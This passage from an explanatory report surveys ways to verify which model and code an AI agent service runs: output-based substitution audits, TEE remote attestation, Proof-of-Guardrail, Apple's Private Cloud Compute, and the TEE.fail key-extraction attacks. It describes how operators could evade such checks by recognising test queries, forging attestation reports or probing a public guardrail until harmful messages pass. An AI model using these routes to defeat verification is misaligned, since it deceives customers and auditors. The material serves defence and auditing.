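|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from a third party | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

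In the last two rows, two different hosts serve the same substitute, the previous release of the advertised model. With the first host, sending 400 requests raises the power at 10% substitution from 0.69 to 0.93, but with the second, more requests don't help at all. How an operator serves the substitute can evidently affect detection as much as which model it is.

These results are encouraging for the gate makers, since Tallow advertises Gemma-4-31B and the smaller Gemma is a natural substitute. An audit costs less than $0.16 in requests and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. But the honest configurations include 4-bit weights, so the test can easily pass a 4-bit copy. Audits with ordinary requests flagged five 4-bit Gemma services between 2% and 53% of the time, and other unusual settings may have caused some of those flags. If Tallow promised 16-bit weights, the auditor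 would have to drop the 4-bit configurations and recalibrate the test.

TokenRhythm also tested plain model services, where the customer writes the whole prompt. Tallow's agent adds its own instructions, search results and memory, and the auditor would need all of these to calculate the surprisals correctly. A false copy of the prompt might well trigger a flag. The one Qwen service that openly added its own system prompt was flagged in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with ordinary requests. The auditor couldn't tell from the flag whether the prompt or the model had caused it.

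### When nobody outside has the weights

API-TAIL needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on Claude or GPT models. If they trust the developer, they can instead compare a reseller with the developer's own service. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the auditor repeatedly asks both services to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models strongly favour some options even when asked to choose at random, so the test compares how often each option comes up. With 250 requests, which cost under five cents, the test had high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models.

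Changing a model's settings can also trigger a flag, and Miao and colleagues note that their test can't distinguish this from a change of model. A long conversation can trigger one too. In Tian's experiments, a genuine Gemma-3-27B asked for a random digit answered 3 in 94% of fresh conversations, but 7 in 77% of long ones. An operator could also recognise such questions as a test, because they look nothing like an ordinary request such as an order for hinges.

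To solve this, Tian uses the customer's real conversation. At each turn, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the developer's official service four times and ranks the reseller's reply among the four official ones by how typical it is of the advertised model. If the reseller is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places. An honest reply therefore comes last one time in five, so only repeated last places are strong evidence of substitution. After four turns, the test detected 81% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 5.6% of honest conversations. Testing Claude Sonnet cost about $0.45 per conversation.

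Some models show a short summary of their reasoning alongside an answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses these summaries. Before the service opens, an auditor with trusted access to the model trains a small add-on that makes its summaries favour a secret set of words. Later, the auditor needs only the published summaries to count how often those words appear. Unlike the other tests in this section, this one requires the operator's cooperation, so it suits a regulator or a large customer better than someone with no ties to the operator.

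The experiments used four small open models, although the method is meant for closed ones too. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected 97.5% to 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject matter. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut this to 79% on mathematics problems. More fundamentally, the test covers only the summaries. If Tallow used the right model to write the summaries and a cheaper one to write to suppliers, every summary would pass.

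### Whether an imperfect test can deter

A test that misses a third of cheats may still be enough to keep an operator honest. An operator that replaces only a tenth of its answers gains 0.5 a month, instead of the 5 it would gain by replacing them all. A monthly chance of discovery $q$ of about 0.26% is then enough to deter a patient operator ($d$ = 0.95), by the honesty condition from the discussion of reputation.

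The tests give some idea of the actual $q$. If an audit has a power of 0.69, a 0.38% chance of a surprise audit each month, or about one audit every 22 years, is enough to deter cheating. Even with a power of 0.33, one audit a decade is enough. Any customer, competitor or journalist can run a 16-cent audit, so an operator with thousands of customers should expect audits far more often than that. The tests should also be public, because they deter an operator only if it knows that it could be audited.

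This calculation assumes that customers hear about a flag, believe it and leave. If they left after every flag, they would also ruin honest operators. At API-TAIL's worst false-alarm rate, 6.9%, an honest operator audited monthly would have a 58% chance of at least one flag within a year. Customers would soon learn to ignore flags, and the deterrent would disappear. Repeating the audit filters out flags caused by chance, but not those that an honest operator's unusual settings trigger every time, so customers should let the operator explain its settings before they leave.

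Repeating a test is also useless when the test has no power. Neither 200 requests nor 200 audits will catch the operator that serves Qwen's previous release in the way that API-TAIL can't detect. They also won't catch an operator that can recognise the tests and answers them honestly, because only audits that look like ordinary work add to $q$.

Finally, some operators have little to lose. An operator that expects to close soon, with a $d$ of 0.5, gains by substituting a tenth of its answers unless the chance of discovery is at least 5% a month. If it also earns only 0.2 a month from honest work, it gains by cheating even when discovery is certain. Many shadow resellers may be in roughly this position. Of the 17 that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by individuals who didn't clearly disclose who they were, and four had shut down by the time the study was written. Some sellers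 in the wider market now display a badge saying that their models have passed verification, but this too is only the seller's claim.

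## Remote attestation of running code

Output tests infer which program Tallow runs from the program's output, while remote attestation gets evidence from the server itself. The server's hardware or firmware records what the server loads and signs a report of it with a key that Tallow can't read. The gate makers can then compare the report with what Tallow advertises.

This record, called a measurement, is a hash of the code and configuration that the machine has loaded. A dishonest program could report the hash of an honest one, so each layer of software measures the next one before starting it. In *RFC 9334*, the IETF's general architecture for attestation, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues describe a machine with three layers. Permanent code in a chip hashes the bootloader, the small program that starts the operating system, and the bootloader then hashes the core of the operating system.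 Tallow could alter the bootloader to give a false hash for the operating system, but the chip would already have recorded the altered bootloader's hash.

A measurement made at startup would be of little use if Tallow's staff could log in afterwards and change the program. The agent therefore runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that other software can't read or alter. Hardware or a hypervisor, which is software that divides one computer into several virtual ones, keeps the TEE isolated. Large models do most of their calculations on a graphics processor (GPU), but Cai and colleagues point out that the main program still runs on the ordinary processor. A hosted model therefore needs protection on both, with an encrypted link between them.

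Attestation can connect the code in a public repository to the machine that answers the firm. Some more familiar protections are easily confused with it but don't make that connection. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the firm's order on its way to Tallow, but any program that holds the key can read it, including the wrong program. Code signing proves who released a program, but not which version is running. Last year's version of the agent, with a bug Tallow has since fixed, still has a valid signature, and so does a version Tallow signed but never ran. A public repository contains the code Tallow wants people to read, which may not be the code it runs, as readers of Grok's published prompts discovered.

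### One exchange, check by check

*RFC 9334* gives names to the parties. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, here Tallow's server. The verifier checks the evidence, and the relying party uses the result to make a decision. The relying party here is the gate makers, who are deciding whether to send Tallow their order. They could run the verifier's software themselves or pay an auditor to do it.

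Suppose Tallow puts its whole agent in a TEE, including Gemma-4-31B, the published prompt and the negotiating software. Gemma's weights take up about 62 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, so the measured program contains the expected hash of the weights file and checks the file against it before using it. The exchange below follows the design in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026), but adds a nonce and a connection key, which several other systems use.

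1. The server loads the agent, and the TEE hashes it to a measurement $m$. The agent creates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one inside the TEE.
2. The firm sends a nonce $n$. The hardware signs a first report containing $m$, $n$ and a hash of the agent's public key $pk$.
3. The firm checks this report, then uses the public key to encrypt its order $x$, which includes the $5.00 limit.
4. The agent writes an email to the hinge supplier, $r$, and computes $d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$.
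5. The hardware signs a second report, which adds $d$:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(m,\; n,\; \mathrm{Hash}(pk),\; d).$$

The firm receives $r$ and $\sigma$. Its verifier makes five checks, each of which catches a different false claim.

| Check | False claim that it catches |
|---|---|
| The signature leads back to the hardware maker's certificate | "A genuine TEE produced this report", when Tallow wrote it |
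| $m$ equals the expected measurement | "We run the published agent", when the server has loaded another program |
| $d$ equals the hash of $x$ and $r$ | "That agent wrote this email for your order", when a cheaper model wrote it or somebody edited it |
| $n$ is the firm's own nonce | "This report is new", when it dates from last month |
| The key in the report is the one the firm is using | "You are connected to this machine", when another machine sits in between |

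The check on $d$ depends on the check on $m$. The hardware signs whatever value of $d$ the program gives it, so the firm has to know that the program calculates $d$ from the real order and email. The firm can confirm this by reading the program's code, provided $m$ shows that the server loaded that code.

The connection key prevents Tallow from using an honest server's report to pass off a different server as honest. Suppose the firm unknowingly connects to a cheaper server, which forwards the nonce to the honest server and returns the honest server's report. The signature, $m$ and $n$ are all correct. If the report contained no key, the firm would then send its order and price limit to a machine it knows nothing about. The key lets the firm encrypt the order so that only the honest server can read it. The cheaper server can forward the encrypted message, but any email it wrote itself would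 fail the check on $d$.

The hinge supplier may also want to check Tallow's email. It has $r$ but mustn't see $x$, so it can't calculate $d$. Even giving it $d$ would be risky. If the firm's orders differ only in the price limit, the supplier could try all 401 prices from $3.00 to $7.00 until the hash matched. Jin and colleagues allow $d$ to cover the answer alone, which would suit the supplier. The firm could also prevent such guessing by adding a long random number to its order.

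### Where the expected measurement comes from

The verifier can check $m$ only if it knows the expected value, called the reference value. If Tallow simply emails this value to the firm, a match proves that the server loaded the program Tallow chose, but that program could contain anything.

The best source for the expected hash is a reproducible build. Two computers that compile the same source code often produce slightly different files, because the compiler may insert details such as the date or a folder's name. These differences change the hash. A reproducible build removes them, so anyone can compile Tallow's public code and get the same $m$. An auditor who has read the code then knows what the server loaded.

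Tallow may prefer to keep its source code secret and publish only the finished program, or image. Experts can take an image apart, but only slowly. Anyone can calculate the hash of the weights of an open model such as Gemma. Outsiders can't learn what a closed model's weights are like from its hash, but Cai and colleagues suggest checking that the same model name always goes with the same hash. This would show that Tuesday's model was the one reviewers rated in March, evidence that ratings attached to a hash lacked.

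Even with a published image, Tallow could build a special version for the gate makers that reveals their limit to a favoured supplier, and give them a reference value to match. To prevent this, Tallow can list every version in a transparency log, a public record that allows additions but not unnoticed deletions. If customers' software accepts only versions in the log, the special version has to appear there too, where anyone can ask what it is for.

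*Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, warns that a log doesn't guarantee that anyone has inspected the software, and that a hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit or public code. Every update also changes $m$, so if Tallow updates its agent weekly, an auditor has 52 versions a year to examine. The Trusted Computing Group suggests that all of a vendor's customers rely on one audit, which spreads the cost.

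### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is a consumer service built on these ideas. It handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) tested a Mac's features and found that it proofread text locally but sent emails to PCC for summaries.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* described the original design in 2024. Before sending a request, the customer's device gets the attested measurements of several servers and compares them with a public log of PCC software. It encrypts the request so that only servers with matching measurements can read it. The device is both verifier and relying party, and its owner doesn't have to do anything. The servers have no remote login and can run only code that Apple has signed and that the measurement covers.

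Apple promised to publish the image of each version within 90 days of entering it in the log, or sooner if the relevant software update came out first. A device may therefore send emails to a version that outsiders can't examine for another three months. Examining it then is too late to protect those emails, but Apple can't remove the version from the log without somebody noticing. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers download the images, check the log's consistency and run a version on their own Mac.

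Researchers also can't easily confirm that a PCC image came from the source code they have read, because Apple publishes only part of the source and PCC has no reproducible builds. Dittmar and colleagues replaced the signature on one of a device's access tokens with zeros, and PCC still answered. The published source includes a check of that signature, so a researcher who had read only the source would have believed the check was working. The team also used a "one-time" token between two and five times. Neither fault lets anyone in without a valid token.

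Matching measurements don't rule out bugs either. In August 2026, Apple paid a researcher $150,000 for finding a flaw in PCC that let an attacker write files with full administrative rights and redirect some of the system's reports, according to *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability* (Amir, 2026).

PCC originally ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google's cloud, with Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs, while the original servers stayed in use. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the attestation of any component that could leak customers' data now relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps a public-style, append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service, and it still decides which software its devices will accept.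 Google Cloud says that the two companies have made the software underneath PCC open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

These protections weren't all in place at the start. Apple said it would phase them in during a preview over the summer and publish an updated security guide later in the year. Apple also uses older methods of reassurance, such as a published report (Apple, 2026) in which the accountants Ernst & Young examined its controls over how it prepared PCC servers in the year to April 2026.

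Companies that sell models to businesses also offer attestation. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes an encrypted hosting service that uses two arrangements from *RFC 9334*. On servers with AMD processors, software on the customer's computer sends a nonce and checks the evidence. *RFC 9334* calls this the background-check model, by analogy with an employer contacting an applicant's old university. On servers with Intel processors, Intel checks the evidence and issues a signed token that expires within minutes. The server shows this token to customers like a passport. In both cases, NVIDIA's evidence covers the GPU.

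Cohere describes its code as open source and reproducibly built, and it publishes the expected measurements in signed releases. If so, customers can check more of its service than of PCC. Tallow could run its agent's model on such a service, but Tallow's own prompt, tools and memory would still need separate evidence.

### The cost of a TEE, and of measuring everything

A busy server loses little speed in a TEE. Cai and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a single NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, with and without a TEE. With 64 requests at a time, the TEE reduced output from 971 to 943 tokens per second, or 2.9%, and increased the wait for an answer to begin from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, it reduced output from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or 15%. An operator with many customers is closer to the first case. Gemma-4-31B is about four times the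 size of the model tested, so Tallow's figures could differ.

Measuring an agent takes longer because it has so many parts. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that measures these parts in layers. The bottom layer is the platform, which consists of the protected machine, its GPU and the software that supervises the agents. Above it are the model, any add-on weights that adapt it, the agent's code and the policy that limits what the agent may do. The top layer changes with every request and contains the customer's input, the customer's own policy and the result.

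Measuring the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 seconds and the agent 1.6 seconds. A 25-second delay before every email to a hinge supplier would be too long, but these parts rarely change, so Omega keeps their measurements in protected memory and adds only the new ones to each report. Bodea and colleagues call this differential attestation. Measuring the input and output took about 0.2 seconds.

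Measuring each layer separately also makes a mismatch easier to explain. If Tallow updates its negotiating code but not Gemma, only the agent's measurement changes. With one hash for everything, the firm would know only that something was different. Separate measurements also let an auditor who has already approved the platform and the model examine just the new code.

Omega's reports include the customer's nonce and bind a connection key, much as the exchange above does. Bodea and colleagues checked the protocol with a program that searches for every possible attack by someone who controls the network. It confirmed that, if the hardware's own attestation works, a customer who accepts a report has received a result from a genuine copy of Omega. The proof covers only the protocol, which the software may not follow perfectly.

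The prototype also lacked the hardware barrier that should separate agents from the software supervising them, and the speed tests left out the measured startup. Bodea and colleagues estimated that the missing barrier would slow an agent by at most 0.03%. In the tests, each step of an agent's work took 36% longer than in ordinary containers (lightweight packages of software that share one operating system) and 7% longer than in ordinary virtual machines. Confidential mode reduced the model's throughput by less than 3%, which agrees well with the measurement by Cai and colleagues.

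### Proof-of-Guardrail

An operator may be willing to prove one fact about its agent without revealing the rest. Proof-of-Guardrail, from Jin and colleagues, proves that a particular guardrail ran. A guardrail is a separate program that examines an agent's messages or actions and blocks those that break its rules. Tallow could prove that it ran a guardrail to block any email containing a customer's price limit, while keeping its negotiating prompt secret.

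The guardrail is open source and sits inside a public wrapper program, which handles all of the agent's input and output. The TEE measures the wrapper and the guardrail together as $m$. The wrapper then loads the private agent as secret data. When the agent answers, the wrapper applies the guardrail, and the hardware signs $m$ and $d$. A customer who checks $m$ and $d$ knows that this answer went through this guardrail, but learns nothing about the agent's prompt.

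Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use tools and post messages on its owner's behalf. They ran it in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's cloud TEE. The two guardrails they used were Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki, a program that checks factual claims against web searches.

They then tampered with a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the signed report 100 times, and the agent's answer 100 times. The verifier detected every change. The result mainly confirms that the software applies hashes and signatures correctly, since they should detect any such change.

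Response times rose by 25% to 38%. On the dataset used to test Llama Guard, for example, the average went from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. Producing a report took about a tenth of a second more, and checking it took five milliseconds. The slowdown came from encryption and the relays that connect the TEE to the network. The model ran elsewhere, so these figures don't conflict with the small loss that Cai and colleagues measured on a GPU.

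The server cost 18.5 times as much, rising from about one cent an hour to 19 cents, or roughly $140 a month, because a Nitro enclave has to keep the whole system in memory and so needs a bigger machine. That might make a hobbyist with a free chatbot give up, but it is a small expense for an operator that handles thousands of hinge orders.

The guardrail was much less reliable than the proof. Llama Guard caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 59% of the messages it flagged were unsafe. Together these figures give an F1 score of 0.56, where 1 is perfect. Loki did better, with an F1 of 0.76 on false claims. An agent could therefore present a valid proof with an answer that the guardrail should have blocked.

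Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can run a private copy and try different wordings until a harmful message gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its readers and still has valid proof for every answer. They warn that nobody should interpret or advertise the proof as proof of safety. They suggest that customers insist on guardrails that researchers have tested and recommend, though attackers will also study any guardrail that is widely recommended.

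They also demonstrated the system as a chatbot on Telegram. A user asked whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token, and requested an attested answer. The bot advised against it and offered the report. In this version, $d$ covered the answer but not the question. That did no harm here, because the answer mentioned the $20,000 and the token. If the answer had been just "Yes", a dishonest operator could have presented the same report with a different question. The bot's message also included the claim that the TEE was verified, which gives the user no assurance until they check the report.

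### An agent that calls another company's model

Suppose Tallow's agent runs in a TEE and passes all five checks, but its measured code sends each order to a model on another company's servers. The attestation report covers the code that sent the request and the rules for choosing where to send it. It also covers the exact text sent and received if the code includes both in the signed data. It doesn't cover the program that produced the reply. Even if Tallow's report is valid, the other company could have served a cheaper model or kept a copy of the firm's $5.00 limit.

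The experiments in Proof-of-Guardrail had this limitation. The agent used GPT-5.1 through an outside service, and the wrapper sent text to Llama Guard through the gateway OpenRouter. The proof established that the public code had requested a verdict from Llama Guard and acted on the reply, but not that the reply came from Llama Guard. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their system uses outside services and leave customers to decide whether to trust those services.

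The measured code can at least make sure it reaches the right company by containing the expected certificate of that company's server and refusing any connection whose certificate doesn't match. This stops Tallow from redirecting the request to its own server. With a gateway such as OpenRouter, though, the certificate identifies the gateway, not the company that runs the model behind it.

A better solution is for the other company to attest its model too. Tallow's agent would then act as a verifier, with the reference value for the model service in its code, and would send the order only after checking a fresh report. Since $m$ covers that code, a customer who had read it would know that the agent makes this check every time, and wouldn't have to contact the model company. A service like Cohere's could work this way. If the model company offers no attestation, the firm has to rely on that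 company's reputation and on tests of the model's outputs.

The same limits apply to tools. If the agent looks up hinges in an outside catalogue, its report can show which catalogue it searched and what results it received, but not whether the catalogue left out the cheapest supplier.

### Prompts and memory that arrive later

Suppose the model runs inside the TEE, but the agent's private prompt arrives after the hardware has measured the program. Proof-of-Guardrail is designed this way. Tallow could delete the instruction to keep the customer's limit secret without changing $m$. The report covers the program that read the prompt, any guardrail in that program, and the order and email that $d$ commits to. It establishes that the program accepted a prompt, but not what the prompt said.

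The program can close most of this gap by hashing the prompt when it arrives and adding the hash to the signed data. The firm still can't read the prompt, but it can check that Tallow used the version that an auditor approved, or the same version as last week. Omega similarly measures an agent's components as it fetches them. The program must hash the prompt itself and then use that same copy. Otherwise Tallow could supply the approved prompt for hashing and a different one for the negotiation.

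Late data is more dangerous if it can contain code. A private agent that can run commands inside the TEE might switch off the guardrail or submit a false answer for signing, and the startup measurement would still match. Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only text, such as prompts, that the wrapper never executes. This would restrict the many agents that work by writing and running small programs. Those programs would need a separate enclosure where they couldn't affect the wrapper.

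Memory is harder to check than a prompt because it is supposed to change. After a week of haggling, the agent's memory contains offers, refusals and notes about each supplier, so nobody could have published a reference value for it in advance. But each report could include a hash of the memory before and after the exchange. The firm could then check that Wednesday's session began with the same memory Tuesday's ended with, which would reveal whether Tallow had edited the notes overnight.

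Tallow might also restore an old copy of the memory, from before the agent turned down a price of $4.60. The old copy is genuine, so a signature on it would still be valid. Omega guards against this by encrypting each entry and numbering it with a counter that only goes up. When the agent reads its memory, the system compares the numbers and detects an outdated copy.

PCC avoids the problem by deleting a customer's data once it has answered the request. Other services may not want to do this, because customers like an assistant that remembers them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that Google plans to add server-side memory to Private AI Compute, its private AI service, so that an assistant can pick up on one device where it left off on another.

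Even an unbroken chain of hashes proves only that the memory is the one the agent saved. If a supplier falsely told the agent that steel prices had doubled, and the agent recorded this, every later report would correctly show that the note was unchanged.

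## What attestation leaves to trust

Attestation proves mathematically only that somebody with a particular secret key signed Tallow's report. The gate makers still have to believe that the key is inside a genuine chip, that nobody has copied it, and that the chip measured the program correctly. Advocates sometimes present attestation as a way to replace trust in the operator with mathematics, and Google Cloud tells customers that its attestation service lets them verify that their programs run on "authentic, untampered hardware". *Intel TDX Demystified* (2023), a study of Intel's technology for protected virtual machines, describes a more modest aim, reducing the root of trust to "the processors and their vendors". In practice a verifier usually relies on several other parties too.

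### What stands behind a valid signature

The chipmaker puts a secret key into each chip at the factory and signs a certificate for the key. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, points out that anyone who obtained such a key, or could certify a new one, could produce valid reports of any measurement without the chip. The gate makers therefore depend on the chipmaker, Intel, to have generated the keys properly, guarded any copies, and certified only real chips.

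Attestation also depends on the chip's design, which outsiders can examine only in part. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, tried to work out how NVIDIA's H100 protects data. The driver was the only open-source component, so they pieced together much of the rest from patents and a presentation. These sources differed on which processor inside the GPU produces the attestation report. Gu and colleagues thought the difference harmless but couldn't find out which account was right.

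Firmware is the low-level software that starts a machine, and on a rented virtual machine some of it comes from the cloud company. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 post on the forum ethresear.ch, reports that Google publishes its finished firmware and signs the expected measurement, but doesn't publish the source code, and that outsiders can't rebuild the file. Customers can therefore confirm that a machine started with Google's firmware, but they can't easily tell what the firmware does. The post's author works at Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, and says the criticisms apply to Ritual too.

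Somebody also has to run the verifier. Google Cloud offers customers its own verification service, "if your trust model allows it" (*Confidential VM attestation*). If Tallow rented its server from Google and this service checked it, Google would supply both the machine and the verdict on it. Intel (2024) noted in a presentation that a cloud company's own service doesn't separate the verifier from the owner of the infrastructure. A service run by the application's vendor does separate them, but the vendor here is Tallow, which would be checking itself. Intel's example of an independent service was its own, which is independent of Google but not of the chipmaker. The gate makers could instead run a verifier themselves using Intel's library, though this would take more work.

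### Isolation, measurement and custody

Even with honest chipmakers, sound firmware and a careful verifier, the firm still relies on whoever houses the server. The ethresear.ch post distinguishes isolated execution, measurement and custody, which people often conflate. Custody concerns who physically controls the hardware and whether it is intact. A chipmaker can build isolation and measurement into a processor, but it can't control where the processor goes after the sale.

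Rezabek (2026) notes that an attestation report certifies the processor's model, the version of its internal code and what it loaded, but gives no evidence of its location. The processor can't detect whether it is in a guarded data centre or a garage. Isolation and measurement can't make up for bad custody, because both depend on hardware that nobody has tampered with. Someone who has tampered with it may be able to copy the key that signs the reports and use it to forge reports that look genuine.

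In autumn 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had extracted signing keys from Intel machines with the highest trust status, using physical access to the servers and less than $1,000 of equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of this kind of attack at about $170,000. They signed false reports with the keys, and the reports passed verification. They also extracted a secret key from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor.

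The attack also undermined GPU attestation. NVIDIA's protection depends on a protected virtual machine on an ordinary processor to check the GPU's report. Once Chuang and colleagues could fake the processor's side of the attestation, they could present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They then ran AI programs without protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

Suppose Tallow owns its server and extracts the key. Tallow can then write a report that contains the published agent's measurement, the firm's nonce, a connection key that Tallow controls, and the hash of the real order and email. All five of the firm's checks will pass even though a cheaper model is negotiating. Tallow can also read the firm's $5.00 limit, because the firm will have encrypted it with a key that Tallow controls.

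In its security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel said the research didn't change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gave the same reason for planning no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies had already excluded these attacks from the protection they promised. But Chuang and colleagues found that many applications used TEEs so that nobody would have to trust the operator. They report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption in its current processors, so they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

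### When the suspect owns the machine

How much this matters to the gate makers depends on where Tallow keeps its server. If the server is in Tallow's own office, Tallow, the party they suspect, has unlimited unsupervised access to it, so a valid report adds little to Tallow's word. Attestation may still expose honest mistakes and remote intruders.

If Tallow rents the machine from a large cloud company, its staff never touch it. The ethresear.ch post describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control at Google's data centres. To extract a key there, Tallow would probably have to bribe an insider to bring in equipment, attach it to a running server and leave unnoticed, which seems like a lot of effort to save money on a language model.

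Flashbots, which runs services for the Ethereum blockchain inside TEEs, explains in *Mind the Gap* why this problem got little attention for years. A company that put its own program on Google's servers had a contract with Google and could sue. It wanted protection from other tenants and intruders, and it knew where its machine was because it had rented it. Here Tallow rents the machine and the gate makers have no contract with the cloud company, so they need evidence that the report came from a guarded data centre. An ordinary attestation report doesn't contain that evidence.

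### What three cloud companies ask customers to trust

The ethresear.ch post compared Google Cloud, Microsoft's Azure and AWS Nitro in the first half of 2026. It concluded that customers had to trust the cloud company in all three cases, though for different things.

Google used Intel's standard attestation, which anyone can verify with public tools. But the attestation report didn't show that the machine belonged to Google. Someone could download Google's firmware, run it on a suitable machine in a basement and get a report that looked just like one from Google's data centre.

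Azure provided evidence of custody through a certificate chain that leads back to Microsoft. But Microsoft puts a layer of software between the hardware and the customer's program. The processor measures Microsoft's layer, which then reports on the program. Microsoft has published the source code for this layer, but outsiders couldn't confirm that the running version came from it. In its FAQ, Microsoft calls part of the process "opaque to the user".

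AWS Nitro is the simplest to check because a single signature from AWS covers both the measurement and AWS's ownership of the machine. Unlike the Intel and AMD systems, Nitro doesn't encrypt memory, so it offers no protection against an AWS insider with physical access. The Proof-of-Guardrail experiments used Nitro, so their reports depend on AWS for isolation, measurement and custody.

Google has since filled the gap described in the post. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how to look up a processor's identifier in a public registry of Google's machines, which lists the machine's region and the date Google last renewed its attestation certificates. Another check ties the report to one virtual machine, so an operator can't substitute a report from another. Flashbots has added the registry to its verification software.

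| Cloud service | What the hardware or cloud company attests | Evidence of custody | What the customer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud with Intel TDX | The virtual machine's startup state | Google's public registry, added after the post | Firmware with unpublished source code, and the registry's accuracy |
| Azure | Microsoft's layer, which reports on the customer's program | A certificate from Microsoft | That the running layer matches the published code |
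| AWS Nitro | The customer's program | The same AWS signature | AWS, for everything |

The registry would expose Tallow's forged report. Intel's certificate for the stolen key contains the identifier of Tallow's own processor, and Tallow can't change the identifier without invalidating Intel's signature. The gate makers would look up the identifier and not find it among Google's machines. They would still rely on Google to keep the registry accurate and its buildings secure.

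### Signed statements of ownership

Google's registry covers only Google's machines. Intel has designed a scheme that any hosting company could use, the Platform Ownership Endorsement. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines its format. The hosting company, or somebody acting for it, signs a statement that the machine with a certain identifier belongs to a named owner between two dates. The verifier compares that identifier with the one in the machine's attestation evidence and, if they match, adds the owner's name to its record of the machine.

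Intel doesn't sign these statements, and the format doesn't specify whose signature a verifier should accept. Tallow could sign a true statement that Tallow owns the server in its office. The gate makers would have to decide in advance to accept only statements from, say, three large hosting companies. They would also have to check both who signed the statement and who owns the machine, because these can be different parties.

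A statement of ownership also doesn't prove that the owner still has the machine. Flashbots points out that a stolen server keeps its identifier until somebody factory-resets it, so the thief could keep producing reports that match the old statement. A dishonest hosting company could also hand over a machine without resetting it. The scheme can't cancel a single statement early, and Intel's software makes each one valid for five years by default, although Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. Careful records can limit the danger, but the customer has to trust the hosting company to keep them.

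*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a stronger link, tying the virtual machine's report to evidence from a separate security chip in the same server so that an operator can't combine a report from its own machine with evidence from a cloud company's. The method can also measure the software that manages the virtual machines, which Intel's scheme leaves out. The researchers built a version on Google Cloud. Flashbots, which helped develop the idea, concedes that the method needs access to parts of the server that some cloud companies don't offer.

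Intel's scheme is further from use than Google's registry. The document by Bronk and colleagues is an individual draft from July 2026, and according to the ethresear.ch post from earlier that year, Intel hadn't yet released the tools. The post's author knew of no equivalent for AMD's processors.

### Lists of known machines

A verifier can also keep an allow-list of the particular machines it will accept. Chuang and colleagues suggest this as a stricter remedy, since a key from any other processor is then useless. The researchers attacked BuilderNet, a Flashbots service, in a test. Flashbots says the service requires its operators to use approved clouds and checks their network addresses against a list. According to the ethresear.ch post, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had such controls or added them.

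Somebody has to establish that a machine belongs on the list. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests that an outside body certify the location and that the site have intrusion detection. A group of companies that also uses the name Proof of Cloud sends human witnesses to confirm that a hosting company has a particular machine. This is slow because the witnesses must check every processor.

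Apple does much of this itself. It keeps its ledger of Google's servers to reduce the risk of tampering with the hardware before it enters service. For its own servers, Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each machine and activating a tamper switch, and checks the machine again when it reaches the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process, according to a 2024 Apple announcement quoted in Arcium's *Beyond Apple's Promises*. These precautions are sensible, but a customer learns of them from Apple and its auditors, much as the gate makers would learn about Tallow's security from an audit report.

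Like identity checks, allow-lists are hardest on small operators. An honest operator with a server in its office can't easily prove that it hasn't tampered with the machine, so it will probably have to rent one from a company already on the list.

### Whether reputation has only moved

A sceptic could say that attestation has moved the need for a good reputation from Tallow to Intel and Google. Gloria Z similarly writes that attestation without auditable hardware and software would have "only shifted trust to the hardware vendors". The ethresear.ch comparison supports this view, as does the industry's response to the 2025 attacks, which was largely to require that machines be in approved places.

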